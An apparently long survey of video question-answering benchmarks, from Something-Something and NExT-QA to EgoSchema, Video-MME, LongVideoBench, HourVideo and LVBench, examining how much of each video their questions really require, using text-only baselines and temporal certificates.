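By 2022 many video tests used sentences instead of fixed labels. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* tests whether questions such as "why did the boy fall?" really require more than one frame. Its method, the atemporal probe, builds on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP converts each of a handful of shuffled frames into a list of numbers. A small network then selects one of these lists, and the program picks the answer whose text fits it best, ignoring the rest of the video.

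On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model must pick the right caption for a video from five options, the probe scored 93.2% using one selected frame out of 16, compared with 92.1% for the best video model at the time. CLIP scored 84.8% with a single frame that wasn't selected this way, so choosing the frame well added about eight points. A single-frame baseline that uses any frame can therefore make a test look more dependent on video than it is. The probe also beat the best video model on How2QA, which has questions about instructional videos, by 65.1% to 60.9%. Many of the counting questions there needed only one frame that showed enough of the items.

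NExT-QA is a harder case because its designers wrote questions about causes and the order of events. With five options per question, the probe got 49.2%, and a video model called HGA got 50.4% using the same CLIP features. If the probe guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew the answer to about 37% of the questions. The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, since HGA also got about half the questions wrong. HGA led 52.1% to 46.7% on questions about order and was slightly behind on questions about causes.

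The researchers then used several copies of the probe to pick out the questions that could not be answered from a single frame. The probe scored 20.2% on these, which is chance, but that result is nearly automatic because the probes had chosen the questions. The more informative result is that HGA still scored 44.1%, against 49.7% on the full set (here without the CLIP features). This subset separates the two models by 24 points and the full set hardly separates them, so the subset is probably the better test of whether a model uses the video.

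This kind of filtering is still necessary. *CircuitProbe (2025)*, a study of how video language models process visual input, takes its questions from a test called STAR but removes those that can be answered from a single frame or with common sense.

Lei and colleagues varied the training instead. They trained their single-frame model on one random frame of each video, and a second version on four frames, with two extra layers that take the frames' order into account. The task is to find the video that matches a piece of text. They used three standard collections and two new search tasks they built from Something-Something version 2. In one, the text is the full description, such as "Throwing keys in the air and catching it", and in the other it is only the template, "Throwing something in the air and catching it". The table gives the share of searches in which the top result was right.

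| Search task | Trained on 1 frame | Trained on 4 frames | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT | 36.8% | 39.9% | 3.1 points |
| DiDeMo | 47.4% | 49.2% | 1.8 points |
| ActivityNet Captions | 43.0% | 45.9% | 2.9 points |
| Something-Something, full description | 36.4% | 44.1% | 7.7 points |
| Something-Something, template only | 42.0% | 77.0% | 35.0 points |

The last two rows use the same videos. When the text mentions keys, a model can narrow the search by looking for keys, and training on several frames adds fairly little. Without the noun, training on several frames adds 35 points. Some of that gain may come from an extra round of video training that only the four-frame version received, but that version had the same advantage in the first three rows and gained no more than about three points there.

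More training data also narrowed the difference on the standard collections. When Lei and colleagues trained both versions on 17 million images and videos instead of 5 million, the single-frame model was 1.2 points behind on MSRVTT and slightly ahead on DiDeMo. So a model could improve on those collections entirely by getting better at recognizing still images.

### Are the acted clips too artificial?

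One objection to Something-Something is that recognizing actions such as "Pretending to poke something" has little practical use. Workers were paid to make the clips, which last about four seconds and show a person handling an object or moving a camera. A program could do well on all 174 templates and still be useless for following a football match. Workers may also give themselves away when they pretend, for example by moving too deliberately, and a program could learn those cues instead of what happens to the object.

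Goyal and colleagues chose acted clips because they thought online videos were largely unsuitable for their purpose. An online video usually contains several scenes and camera changes, so one label for the whole video doesn't identify which movement it describes. Labels for film excerpts and sports broadcasts also depend on cultural knowledge. In a short clip made for one sentence, the words match the movement. The team described this first version as roughly at the level of teaching a one-year-old, and planned to add more complicated descriptions as networks improved.

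Some evidence suggests that what networks learn from such actions carries over to new classes. In their preprint, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained one copy of a network on 40 temporal classes and another on 40 static ones, then froze all but the last layer and adapted both to classes they had not seen. The copy trained on temporal classes did much better than the other on new temporal classes and about as well on new static ones. But the temporal classes came from both Kinetics and Something-Something, so the result supports training on actions that require temporal information to recognize, whether or not they are acted.

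I think the objection is right about the range of the test and wrong about its purpose.

Four-second clips can test whether a program notices that a cup moved left instead of right. This is hard to isolate in a film or a sports match, where the picture contains hundreds of other clues. The clips are too short to test whether a program can follow a long event.

### Scores since 2017

Accuracy on version 1 rose from 11.5% in 2017 to 49.9% (Liu and colleagues) and 53.4% (Martinez and colleagues) in 2019. On version 2, *Representing Videos as Discriminative Sub-graphs for Action Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reached 65.0%, though this was not the highest score by then. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because version 2 has about twice as many training clips.

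Li and colleagues' method suits the templates well. It detects people and objects in a frame and follows each of them through the next few frames, recording its position as well as its appearance. It then takes three to five of these tracked items at a time and compares how their positions change relative to each other with patterns it has learned for each action. The label "Moving something closer to something", for example, practically means that the distance between two objects shrinks.

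Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguities make accuracy look worse than it is. Two people could easily disagree about whether a poked object moved "slightly" or "almost" not at all.

A network that ignored frame order scored 19.7% on version 1, so one that scores 65.0% on version 2 is almost certainly using changes over time, even allowing for version 2's extra training clips. It is harder to tell how often it does so, because people could recognize many of the templates from shuffled frames, and a network may be able to as well. Two networks that score 65% overall could still differ widely on the 18 templates that people could not recognize from shuffled frames.

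## From labels to questions, and how much video a question needs

A program trained on the 174 Something-Something templates can report that somebody knocked a cup over, but not whether it was an accident, what the person did next or what colour the cup was, because the list has no labels for those things. Someone has to write every class in advance and find clips for it. A question can be about a cause, an intention, the order of two events or a small detail, and the same video can have any number of questions.

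Scoring the answers is difficult. Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023) used multiple choice in *EgoSchema* because they thought fixed lists of labels were too narrow for the variety of human behaviour and knew that the usual automatic measures for free text are poor. Such tests became practical once large language models could answer new questions in words.

### Questions from captions and plot summaries

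The easiest way to get questions is to convert existing text. *Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* (2021) reports that MSRVTT-QA and the smaller MSVD-QA were both built this way in 2017, from collections of captioned videos. A caption like "a man is playing a guitar" can become "What is a man playing?", with the answer "guitar". MSRVTT-QA has 243,680 question-answer pairs for 10,000 videos, which average 15 seconds. But a caption contains little information about its video, so the questions vary little and often repeat each other, according to *ActivityNet-QA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

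In *MovieQA*, Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) had already paid people to write 14,944 questions about 408 films. The researchers wanted questions about motives and emotions, such as why Forrest Gump runs for three years (because Jenny left him). Showing the writers whole films was too expensive, so they read plot summaries from Wikipedia. For each question, they marked the smallest set of sentences needed to ask and answer it. Other workers then matched those sentences to the footage, which took about two hours per film. This gave 6,462 of the questions a video clip, averaging about 200 seconds.

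MovieQA was a good test of reading but a weak test of vision. *DeepStory* (2017) points out that most MovieQA questions can be answered from dialogue, scripts and plot summaries alone. *Towards Long-Form Video Understanding* (Wu and Krähenbühl, 2021) reports that language-only methods dominated the benchmark by 2021.

For ActivityNet-QA, Yu and colleagues had people write questions about 5,800 of the ActivityNet videos, which average three minutes. Each video has ten questions: one about motion, one about where things are, one about order ("What happened to the person before playing violin?"), and seven that the writers chose freely. Someone other than the writer answered each question and could reject it as unanswerable. Answers have at most five words.

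Programs still did not answer these questions in their own words. Yu and colleagues made each of the 1,000 most common training answers a class, so a program chose from a fixed list, as in action classification, but was also given a question. Those 1,000 answers cover 85.6% of the test answers, which made 85.6% the highest possible score. Their best program scored 31.8% overall, 41.2% on the free questions and 2.5% on the questions about order. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly. Researchers now often use a GPT model to judge whether an answer means the same as the key, so the older scores are not comparable with the newer ones.

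### Cause, order and the 20 tasks of MVBench

People wrote both the questions and the answers in NExT-QA (2021). *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) reports that 48% of the questions are causal, such as "Why did the shortest girl cover her mouth near the end of the video?", and 29% are temporal, such as what the man in red does before the man in white cuts a ribbon. The rest are descriptive, such as how the people in the video are related. The set has 5,440 videos averaging 44 seconds, according to *TraveLER* (2024).

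These questions are harder to answer from a caption, but many are easy to guess. Min, Buch and colleagues (2024), in *MoReVQA*, gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, the questions and options without the video, and it answered 48.5% correctly. The atemporal probe got 49.2% from one well-chosen frame, though the two may have used different portions of the test. People usually cover their mouths for only a handful of reasons, for example, and a language model can learn these from text. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) adds that models released since 2021 may have had NExT-QA in their training data.

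By 2023 there were enough annotated video sets to assemble a test from their parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MVBench*, took nine kinds of question from tests on still images and added time to them. "Is the man on the stage?" became "What direction is the man moving?" This gave them 20 tasks, including these:

- finding which of three objects hides something after a person has shuffled them
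- counting how often someone launches an object across a table
- predicting which two objects will collide if a cylinder is removed
- explaining why a character in a television series did something

Each task has 200 questions, on clips that mostly last 5 to 35 seconds. The videos and correct answers come from 11 existing datasets. ChatGPT turned the datasets' annotations into questions where necessary, and most of the wrong options come from the same annotations.

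Li and colleagues put the chance level at 27.3%. A language model without the video scored 34.7%, and VideoChat, one of the best video models they tested, scored 35.5%. The real chance level is probably higher, because some tasks have an option that is never right. In the "action antonym" task, the options are the correct action, its opposite and "not sure". Guessing between the first two gives a 50% chance, and the text-only model scored 49.5%. It scored 53.0% on the task that asks whether an object exists, where the example question offers "yes", "no" and "not sure".

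Li and colleagues' own model, VideoChat2, scored 51.1%, and 60.4% when they built it on a better language model. Giving the first version more than 16 frames per clip did not help (51.1% with 32 frames, 51.0% with 64), so 16 frames gave that model all the information it could use. VideoChat's score rose from 22.8% to 35.5% when Li and colleagues ended the prompt with an opening bracket, which made the model continue with the letter of an option.

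The benchmark's 20 tasks were all designed to need more than a single frame. *Before It Fades* (2026) classifies 18 of them more strictly, listing ten whose answers depend on time, four whose answers do not, and four that mix both kinds of question. It puts action counting among the four that do not depend on time, even though one frame is not enough to count throws, possibly because a count stays the same when the frames are shuffled.

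### LVU and the 30-second test

Wu and Krähenbühl wanted programs to follow a story, and their benchmark, LVU, uses film clips of one to three minutes. Programs make predictions about each clip rather than answering questions. Depending on the task, they predict the relationship between the characters, their way of speaking, the place, the film's director, genre, writer or release year, or the clip's popularity or share of likes on YouTube. Mangalam and colleagues later called tasks like the last two unduly narrow. A more basic objection was that a viewer might not need the whole clip.

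Strafforello, Schutte and van Gemert (2023), in *Are current long-term video understanding datasets long-term?*, tested this on people. One group watched whole clips and chose a label for each. Another group chose labels after watching only one segment of about 30 seconds from each clip. For each clip, the researchers took the segment on which viewers agreed most and checked whether the majority was right.

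| LVU task | Clips | Whole clip | One segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Place | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Way of speaking | 10 | 80% | 60% |

The samples are tiny, and two clips account for the whole difference in the last row. The method also shows only that some segment of the clip is sufficient. On Breakfast, a set of cooking videos tested the same way, the best segments gave 90.0% and full videos 93.3%, but only 54% of the votes across all segments were right. People often couldn't recognize the dish from the early steps. Still, for relationship and place, a program could apparently skip most of the clip and would get no credit for using all of it.

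Strafforello and colleagues contrast this with the question of who is winning a football match, which requires seeing every goal so far.

### The temporal certificate

Mangalam and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much video a question needs. They define the temporal certificate as the smallest set of sub-clips that is both necessary and sufficient to convince a person who hasn't watched the rest of the video that an annotation is correct. The annotation can be a class label, a start and end time, or the right option in a multiple-choice question. The certificate length is the total length of the sub-clips. The term comes from complexity theory, where a certificate is evidence that lets someone check an answer without finding it themselves.

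Annotators measured certificate length by marking the sub-clips they needed. A certificate lasts at least 0.1 seconds, since nobody can reliably mark anything shorter. Two sub-clips less than five seconds apart merge into one, so a pair of two-second moments with a four-second gap presumably counts as eight seconds. Annotators also knew the dataset's general rules. Every Kinetics clip has exactly one of 400 labels, so someone who sees a fraction of a second of skiing can rule out the other 399. Without that rule, they would have to watch all ten seconds to be sure that none of the other actions occurs.

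Mangalam and colleagues measured 100 randomly chosen EgoSchema questions, covering five hours of video. They spent at least two hours on each of 14 other datasets and, if a dataset had classes, looked at one or more examples of each class. EgoSchema's median certificate was about 100 seconds long. LVU's was the next longest, but 5.7 times shorter than EgoSchema's. The others were 10 to 100 times shorter than EgoSchema's according to one passage of the paper, and 25 to 100 times shorter according to another. The table converts these ratios into rough lengths. It also includes MAD, a dataset in which programs search films for a described moment, for which the team gives only an estimate.

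| Dataset | Length of video | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 3 minutes | About 100 seconds (median) |
| LVU | 1 to 3 minutes | About 18 seconds |
| ActivityNet-QA | 3 minutes on average | At most about 10 seconds |
| Kinetics | 10 seconds | At most about 10 seconds; a fraction of a second in the skiing example |
| MAD | 110 minutes on average | A few seconds |

ActivityNet-QA and EgoSchema have videos of about the same length, but their certificate lengths differ by a factor of ten or more. A question like "What is the color of the person's pants?" needs one clear look at the person, however long the video is.

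Suppose a 60-minute film includes a five-second shot of a woman driving out of her village, and the question is what colour her car is. Someone who sees only that shot, and knows which woman the question means, can confirm that the car is green. The certificate is therefore five seconds long, or 0.14% of the film. It would still be five seconds if an editor cut the film down to the three minutes around the shot, or if the shot were part of a ten-hour series.

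A longer film makes the question harder for a model only because the shot is harder to find. With 64 evenly spaced frames, the chance that at least one shows the car is about 9% for the hour-long film and 100% for the three-minute version. Mangalam and colleagues left searching out of the definition because they wanted to measure how much video someone must understand to answer a question. A high score on hour-long videos with short certificates mostly shows that a model can find the relevant footage.

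The definition works less well for some questions, such as how often a red door opens during an hour-long film. Three clips of the door opening do not prove there was no fourth, so a strict verifier would need the whole hour. Mangalam and colleagues let annotators use their judgment when a fact has to be checked in several places. They also told annotators to reject counting questions for EgoSchema, though they gave boredom as the reason.

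Later benchmarks have versions of the same measure. LVBench has a "clue duration" for its questions, and Neptune uses a model, rather than people, to estimate the certificate.

### Building EgoSchema

The footage in EgoSchema comes from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,670 hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. Ego4D also includes narrations by workers who repeatedly paused the video to write what the camera wearer, called C, was doing ("C opens a kitchen cabinet with his left hand"). Mangalam and colleagues cut the footage into three-minute clips and kept those with at least 30 narrations.

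They then gave the narrations, without any video, to GPT-4, Bard and Claude. They asked each model to act as a teacher of a class on long-term video understanding and write three difficult questions about the clip, testing whether students could summarize it or pick out its most important parts. They ruled out questions beginning with "When" or "How many". With a second request, they got one right and four wrong answers per question. In one published example, C spends three minutes in an apartment with a man who plays the guitar and drinks coffee. The question is what the viewer can deduce about their relationship, and the right answer is that it is casual and friendly.

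The researchers filtered out questions with formatting errors and any question that a language model could answer without the narrations. Paid annotators then watched the clips and rejected a question if the marked answer was wrong, if another option was also correct, or if the certificate was shorter than 30 seconds. Because of the 30-second minimum, the long certificates are partly the result of selection. A fifth to a quarter of the questions survived, and more than 97% of those passed a second check. The finished test has 5,063 questions. The answers to 500 are public, and a server scores submissions for the rest.

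At release, the best of four video models, InternVideo, scored 32.1% with 90 frames, where chance is 20%. Another model, mPLUG-Owl, got 27.0% with a single frame, 31.1% with five and only 20.0% with 30, more than its designers had trained it to handle. People did much better:

| Condition for human test-takers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under one minute per question | 67.0% |
| Under three minutes per question | 68.0% |
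| One frame per second, no time limit | 67.2% |
| No constraint | 75.0% |
| Watch first, then read the question, no going back | 76.2% |

Most of these figures come from five hours of video, or about 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of several points and the order of the last two rows is not meaningful. The first row is hard to reconcile with a median certificate of 100 seconds, because people had less than a minute to read the question and five options and watch the video. They presumably skipped through the clip and chose the most likely option. The certificate measures how much video it takes to be convinced of an answer, and choosing the best of five options often takes less.

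### Answering without the video

Min and colleagues were greatly surprised by the text-only score they reported for EgoSchema, but not by the one for NExT-QA. On EgoSchema, PaLM 2 got 41.0% of the full test right without the video, about twice the chance level and nine points above the best video model at release. Their complete system, which also used captions of selected frames and PaLM 2 to reason about them, scored 51.7%. After correcting for guessing among five options, the scores are about 26% for the text-only model and 40% for the complete system, so roughly two thirds of the complete system's corrected score was available from the text.

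Min and colleagues suspect that the language models that wrote the questions and options left a bias in them. One possible source is an instruction in the published prompts, "Make wrong answers significantly longer than correct answers". If that length difference remained in enough questions, choosing the shortest option would beat chance. The wrong answers in the guitar example are also rather dramatic, including that C is an intruder and that C is deeply in love with the man. Someone who has never seen the video but knows that most recordings of daily life are uneventful would pick "casual, friendly".

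The blind filter was meant to catch exactly this, and Mangalam and colleagues thought it was, if anything, too strict, since it also removed questions that the model had guessed by luck. But one round of guessing removes less than it seems to. Suppose half the questions have no cues, so that a model without the video gets them right 20% of the time, and the other half have cues that raise this to 60%. The average is 40%. The filter removes 20% of the first half and 60% of the second, so two thirds of the surviving questions have no cues and one third still do. A second model whose guesses are independent of the first would score

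(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 60%) ≈ 33%,

well above chance. A model that is better at noticing cues would score higher still.

Some later first-person tests have been stricter about questions that models can answer without the video. *SOMA* (2026), a test about behaviour and body motion, had four models answer its questions from the text alone. One of them had helped generate the questions, though it only filled in fixed templates, and *SOMA* removed any question that this model and at least one other got right. In *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), a test on experts helping trainees, five language models scored between 8.7% and 26.7% without the video, where chance is 20%, so even five-option questions can be written so that models do poorly from the text alone. The best video model got 31.1%, and people got 89.7% on a sample.

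The highest EgoSchema score in *LongViTU*'s (2025) comparison is 67.6%, by the video model LongVU. People scored about the same when shown one frame per second, and their best result was nine points higher. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so the current best is probably higher. To know how much the video contributed to the 67.6%, we would need LongVU's score without it, and PaLM 2's 41.0% is only a rough guide to that.

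## Tests on videos of an hour and more: Video-MME, LongVideoBench, HourVideo and LVBench

EgoSchema's clips last three minutes, which was long for a test of this kind in 2023. Models could soon process longer videos. Wu, Li and colleagues point out in *LongVideoBench* (2024) that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 in GPT-4 and millions in Gemini 1.5 Pro, yet the published long-video results for OpenAI's GPT-4o still came from three-minute videos.

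Several teams built tests on longer videos in 2024. Nearly all of their questions are multiple choice. The teams differ mainly in how they tried to make questions depend on a long video rather than on one moment or general knowledge. The scores below date from around each test's release, so they cover models from 2024 and, for LVBench, 2025.

### Three lengths of video: Video-MME

Fu and colleagues collected 900 YouTube videos, 254 hours in total, in 30 categories that include astronomy, esports and magic shows. A third of the videos last under 2 minutes, a third 4 to 15 minutes and a third 30 to 60 minutes.

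Researchers with experience in vision and language watched each video in full, then went back over it to write three questions with four options each. This gave 2,700 questions of 12 types, from recognizing objects to reasoning about the order of events. One published question asks how a man was injured. His injury appears at 3:35 and he reappears at 27:30, and the events in the options are spread over the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly, but three smaller models chose an event that happened close to one of the man's appearances.

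A second person checked every question. The team also gave the questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video, and returned those it could answer to their writers. Gemini scored less than 15% without the video, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is presumably because the filter removed its lucky guesses along with the easy questions, so the score does not show how well a different model would do without the video.

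Extra annotators measured temporal certificates on 90 of the Video-MME videos. The median was 26 seconds for short videos, 165 seconds for medium ones and 891 seconds, almost 15 minutes, for long ones. The figure for long videos is about nine times EgoSchema's. Even so, Qwen-VL-Max, a model built for still images, scored 48.9% on the long videos with only four frames from each, or about one every ten minutes. Correcting for random guessing lowers that score to about 32%. As with EgoSchema, being convinced of an answer takes much more video than picking the likeliest option.

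| Model | Frames per video | Short | Medium | Long | All | All, with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 per second (1 per 2 seconds for long videos) | 81.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 80.0% | 70.3% | 65.3% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| VILA-1.5 | 8 | 68.1% | 58.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 4 | 55.8% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| Video-LLaVA | 8 | 45.3% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 41.6% |

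Every model did worse on longer videos. Fu and colleagues offer three explanations: the long videos have more reasoning questions, a fixed number of frames covers a long video more sparsely, and long inputs are inherently hard for models. Because each length has its own questions, the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from the larger share of reasoning questions and how much from the other two causes.

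Subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 2.8 points on short videos and by 10.1 on long ones. The largest gain in any category was on long sports videos, from 58.3% to 77.5%, probably because commentators name the players and describe the play. Sound helped less than subtitles on long videos (6.2 points), although it contains the same speech.

The comparison between models is uneven because Gemini 1.5 Pro received all the subtitles, while the others received only those that coincided with their sampled frames. VILA-1.5 got about eight subtitles per video, so its 0.4-point gain is weak evidence of how well it could use a full transcript.

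Fu and colleagues did not report a human baseline, so in 2024 nobody could tell how far 81.3% was from what people would score.

### Pointing to a moment: LongVideoBench and MLVU

A question about a detail in a long video can be ambiguous, because "What is the woman wearing?" may have several right answers over an hour. Adding a timestamp can fix this, but Zhou, Shu and colleagues argue in *MLVU* that it turns the task into understanding a short clip or an image, because it tells the model where to look.

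In the format Wu and colleagues call referring reasoning, a question first describes a moment in the video and then asks about it. One question describes a woman at the start of a video who has a headband, a red top and a black backpack, then asks what has changed about the backpack when she comes down from a hill with tall rocks. The options are that a dark red, white or dark blue jacket now hangs from it, or that nothing has changed. The model has to find both scenes and compare them. The questions average 43.5 words because each description has to single out one moment.

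The 3,763 videos come from 119 online channels and include travel guides, cooking, news, film recaps and lessons on history or computer science. They last from 8 seconds to an hour and average just under 8 minutes. The 966 videos in the longest group (15 to 60 minutes) average about 23 minutes. There are 6,678 questions: one for each video under a minute, two for each video of 3 to 10 minutes and three for each video in the longest group. Slightly fewer than half of the questions concern a single moment, and the rest relate several moments. Seven of the 17 question categories involve a line of the subtitles, as in a question about the colour of the heroine's hat when she talks about taking a break.

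Annotators had to watch the whole video before writing anything. A second person checked each question, and a third corrected the faulty ones, about 20% of the total. The annotators also recorded the frame of each moment a question refers to. Using these records, Wu and colleagues found that models did worse when the moment was near the beginning of the video, far from the question at the end of the input, and that moments near the middle were also hard.

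Their main experiment varied the number of frames. The table gives accuracy on the validation questions for videos of 15 to 60 minutes.

| Model | 1 frame | 16 frames | 64 frames | 256 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 52.2% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.8% | 44.0% | 50.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.2% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| Idefics2 | 38.5% | 42.7% | 21.2% | not tested |

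On LongVideoBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 14.6 points between 16 and 256 frames. It gained only 2.5 points on EgoSchema between 16 and 150 frames, so seeing more of the video evidently helps on LongVideoBench. Idefics2, an openly available model, got worse with more frames. At 64 frames its score fell to about chance, which is 20% to 25% for questions with four or five options, even though the frames had not filled its context window. A low score at a high frame count may therefore mean that the model cannot handle so many images, rather than that the questions are difficult.

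Subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on LongVideoBench only from 62.9% to 63.9%, a smaller gain than on Video-MME, probably because the answers are nearly always things a viewer sees, such as an object, an event or a colour. GPT-4o gained six points from subtitles (60.6% to 66.7%), and scored 44.6% with subtitles and no frames. It did worst at putting three or more scenes in the right order, getting 44.3% of those test questions right.

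Wu and colleagues did not report a human baseline either. The answers to the 5,341 test questions are secret, so many researchers use the 1,337 validation questions, or only some of them. *Finding the Right Evidence* (2026), for example, covers the 564 validation questions on the longest videos. A score of 60% on 564 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

MLVU has 3,102 questions about 1,730 videos, which run from three minutes to more than two hours and average about 15 minutes. In three of its nine tasks, Zhou and colleagues insert short clips into an unrelated long video. To test counting, they scatter several Kinetics clips of one action through a video that they have checked does not already contain it, and ask how many times the action happens. They know the correct count because they inserted the clips, so nobody has to search an hour of footage for occurrences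 that annotators missed.

GPT-4o averaged 54.5% on the seven multiple-choice tasks, where chance is 16.7%. It got 42.9% on questions about a single inserted clip and 35.0% on counting. The method's weakness is that inserted clips look out of place, so a model could learn to look for the sudden change of scene, which would not help it find an event that belongs to the video.

Zhou and colleagues also addressed two problems in earlier tests. Their questions about cartoons refer to "the cat" and "the mouse" instead of Tom and Jerry, so that a model cannot answer from what it has read about them. They also wrote the same kinds of question for videos of 3, 6 and 10 minutes, and the models' scores tended to fall as the videos got longer. These results are better evidence for an effect of length than Video-MME's, because the mix of tasks stays the same across lengths.

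### First-person recordings: HourVideo

Suppose a model can answer a question after watching one brief segment of an hour-long video. Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *HourVideo*, argue that such a question only combines finding the segment with understanding a short clip. They tried to avoid this through the form of the questions. Before choosing any videos, they wrote templates for 18 kinds of question in four groups, each intended to draw on several parts of a recording:

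- Summarization: how did the wearer's activities in the apartment differ from those in the restaurant?
- Perception: how long after starting the pizza did the wearer throw away the box?
- Visual reasoning: which of two saws did the wearer use more often to cut wood?
- Navigation: how would the wearer get from the kitchen to the TV remote?

Answering the saw question requires finding every stretch of sawing, since missing one could change the answer. The pizza question may need only two moments, however far apart, so not every template requires long stretches of video.

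HourVideo's footage is from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings also used for EgoSchema. Chandrasegaran and colleagues preferred ordinary household footage to films and television because language models already know many film plots. They looked through 1,470 recordings and kept 500, which last between 20 minutes and two hours and average 45.7 minutes.

GPT-4 drafted most of the questions from Ego4D's written narrations, using separate instructions for each kind of question. The narrations were unreliable. Different narrators of one video might call the same appliance a dishwasher or a "plate rack", and the same person an adult or a teenager. Seven trained annotators therefore spent more than 400 hours checking the drafts against the videos, and a language model rewrote the questions based on their comments.

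Next, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answer every question without the video, and removed any that either model got right. Four experts then spent over 300 hours refining the rest. For instance, they changed "Where did the camera wearer leave the keys?" to ask about the bike keys after the wearer came home from shopping. People wrote another 658 questions from scratch, mostly about causes, room layouts and routes, which the automatic method handled badly. The finished set has 12,976 questions with five options each.

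| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20% |
| GPT-4, no video | 19.6% |
| GPT-4, with captions of each minute by LLaVA-NeXT | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, with captions of each minute by GPT-4 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one frame every two seconds | 37.3% |
| Human experts | 85.0% |

GPT-4's score without the video is a weak check because GPT-4 was one of the two models used in the filter. A model that was not used to build the test would have been more informative, as PaLM 2 was for EgoSchema, where it scored 41%.

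The human score comes from three experts who answered 213 questions about 14 videos they had not annotated. It has a margin of error of about five points, which is small next to the 48-point gap between the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best at describing the sequence of the wearer's activities (59.5%). It did no better than chance on questions about the time between two events (19.7%), the floor plan of a home (21.4%) and the route from one room to another (19.2%). A caption like "the wearer cooks, then washes up" is enough to answer the first kind of question. The others need a record of when and where things happened, and models of the time apparently did not build one.

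In HourVideo, the model normally received all the questions of one kind about a video together. To check whether this leaked information between questions, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 570 questions both in groups and one at a time. It scored 38.9% in groups and 36.8% one at a time, but the cost rose from $846 to $2,621 because the model had to process the video again for each question. Asking the full set one at a time would have cost about $60,000 for one model. The cost of running the test may be why later researchers have used small parts of it. *MMViR* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) used 50 videos and 1,162 questions, and its best method scored 35.3%, which is not comparable with the 37.3% above.

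### LVBench: footage and questions

LVBench has the longest videos of the five tests, 68 minutes on average. (It is unrelated to a 2023 test called *LvBench*, whose videos average 16 minutes.) Wang and colleagues searched YouTube by keyword, found 500 videos at least half an hour long and kept 103, totalling 117 hours. The videos fall into six categories: sports, documentaries, daily life, TV shows, cartoons and recordings of events such as ceremonies.

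The selection rules required each video to have recognizable main characters, a clear beginning and end, steady camera work and, on average, at least one significant event every five minutes. All the critical information had to be visible, so that a model without sound would not be at a disadvantage. Much of HourVideo's footage would probably fail the rule about steady camera work.

Annotators watched each video in full and marked the main events, then wrote questions spread over its whole length. They tended to include a time range in their questions, which made the questions easier and was unfair to models that cannot use timestamps. Wang and colleagues told them to identify the moment by its content where possible, such as by asking how the expression of the person in red changed during the argument in the hallway.

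The annotators had to write questions on each of six capabilities for every video, though a later filter removed some of the questions. One question can test several capabilities. For example, to explain why player number 4 in white pushed over player number 17 in purple, a model has to recognize both players and the push before it can reason about the motive.

| Capability | What the questions ask | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
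|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | Who or what appears, and what they do | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Event understanding | What kind of event or scene change occurs | 30.9% | 67.5% |
| Key information retrieval | A precise detail, such as a revenue figure shown at a conference | 39.3% | 72.8% |
| Temporal grounding | What happens at 29:30, or how long something lasts | 31.8% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning | Why an experiment failed, or what someone intends | 27.0% | 66.5% |
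| Summarization | The main developments or theme | 32.8% | 58.6% |
| All questions | | 33.1% | 67.4% |

Almost every summarization score that Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/58, which suggests that LVBench has only 58 summarization questions, under 4% of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 58.6% would then be 34 right answers, and GPT-4o's 50.0% would be 29. LVBench mostly tests finding and understanding particular events in long videos.

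### The text-only filter and the clue duration

Wang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4 and GLM-4, answer each question without the video, and removed the question if both were right. This left 1,549 questions, or about 13 per hour of video. Annotators had written an average of 24 per hour, which would be about 2,800 in total, so roughly 45% seem to have been lost. Two models guessing at random among four options would both be right only one time in 16. If the filter accounts for most of the loss, the annotators had written many questions that a language model could answer from the text alone, even though the distractors matched the right answer in length and format.

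LVBench's rule is much less strict than HourVideo's. If each model guesses independently, LVBench's rule removes about 6% of the questions that give no clue to the answer. HourVideo's removes 36%, because one model's lucky guess among five options is enough to remove a question. If a language model would get a question right 60% of the time without the video, LVBench's rule has a 36% chance of removing it and HourVideo's has an 84% chance. HourVideo's rule therefore catches more of the questions that can be answered without the video, but it also discards many good ones.

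LVBench's filtering rule seems to have worked anyway. Wang and colleagues gave three later models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed1.5-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) the questions with no frames, and all three scored close to chance. These models were not used in the filtering, so this is a stronger check than the one for HourVideo.

For each question, the annotators also marked the start and end times of the shortest part of the video needed to answer it accurately, called the clue duration. This resembles the temporal certificate, which Fu and colleagues measured on a sample, but LVBench marks a clue duration for every question. A question about a visual detail may need one scene, while a question about causes may need a stretch that includes several related events.

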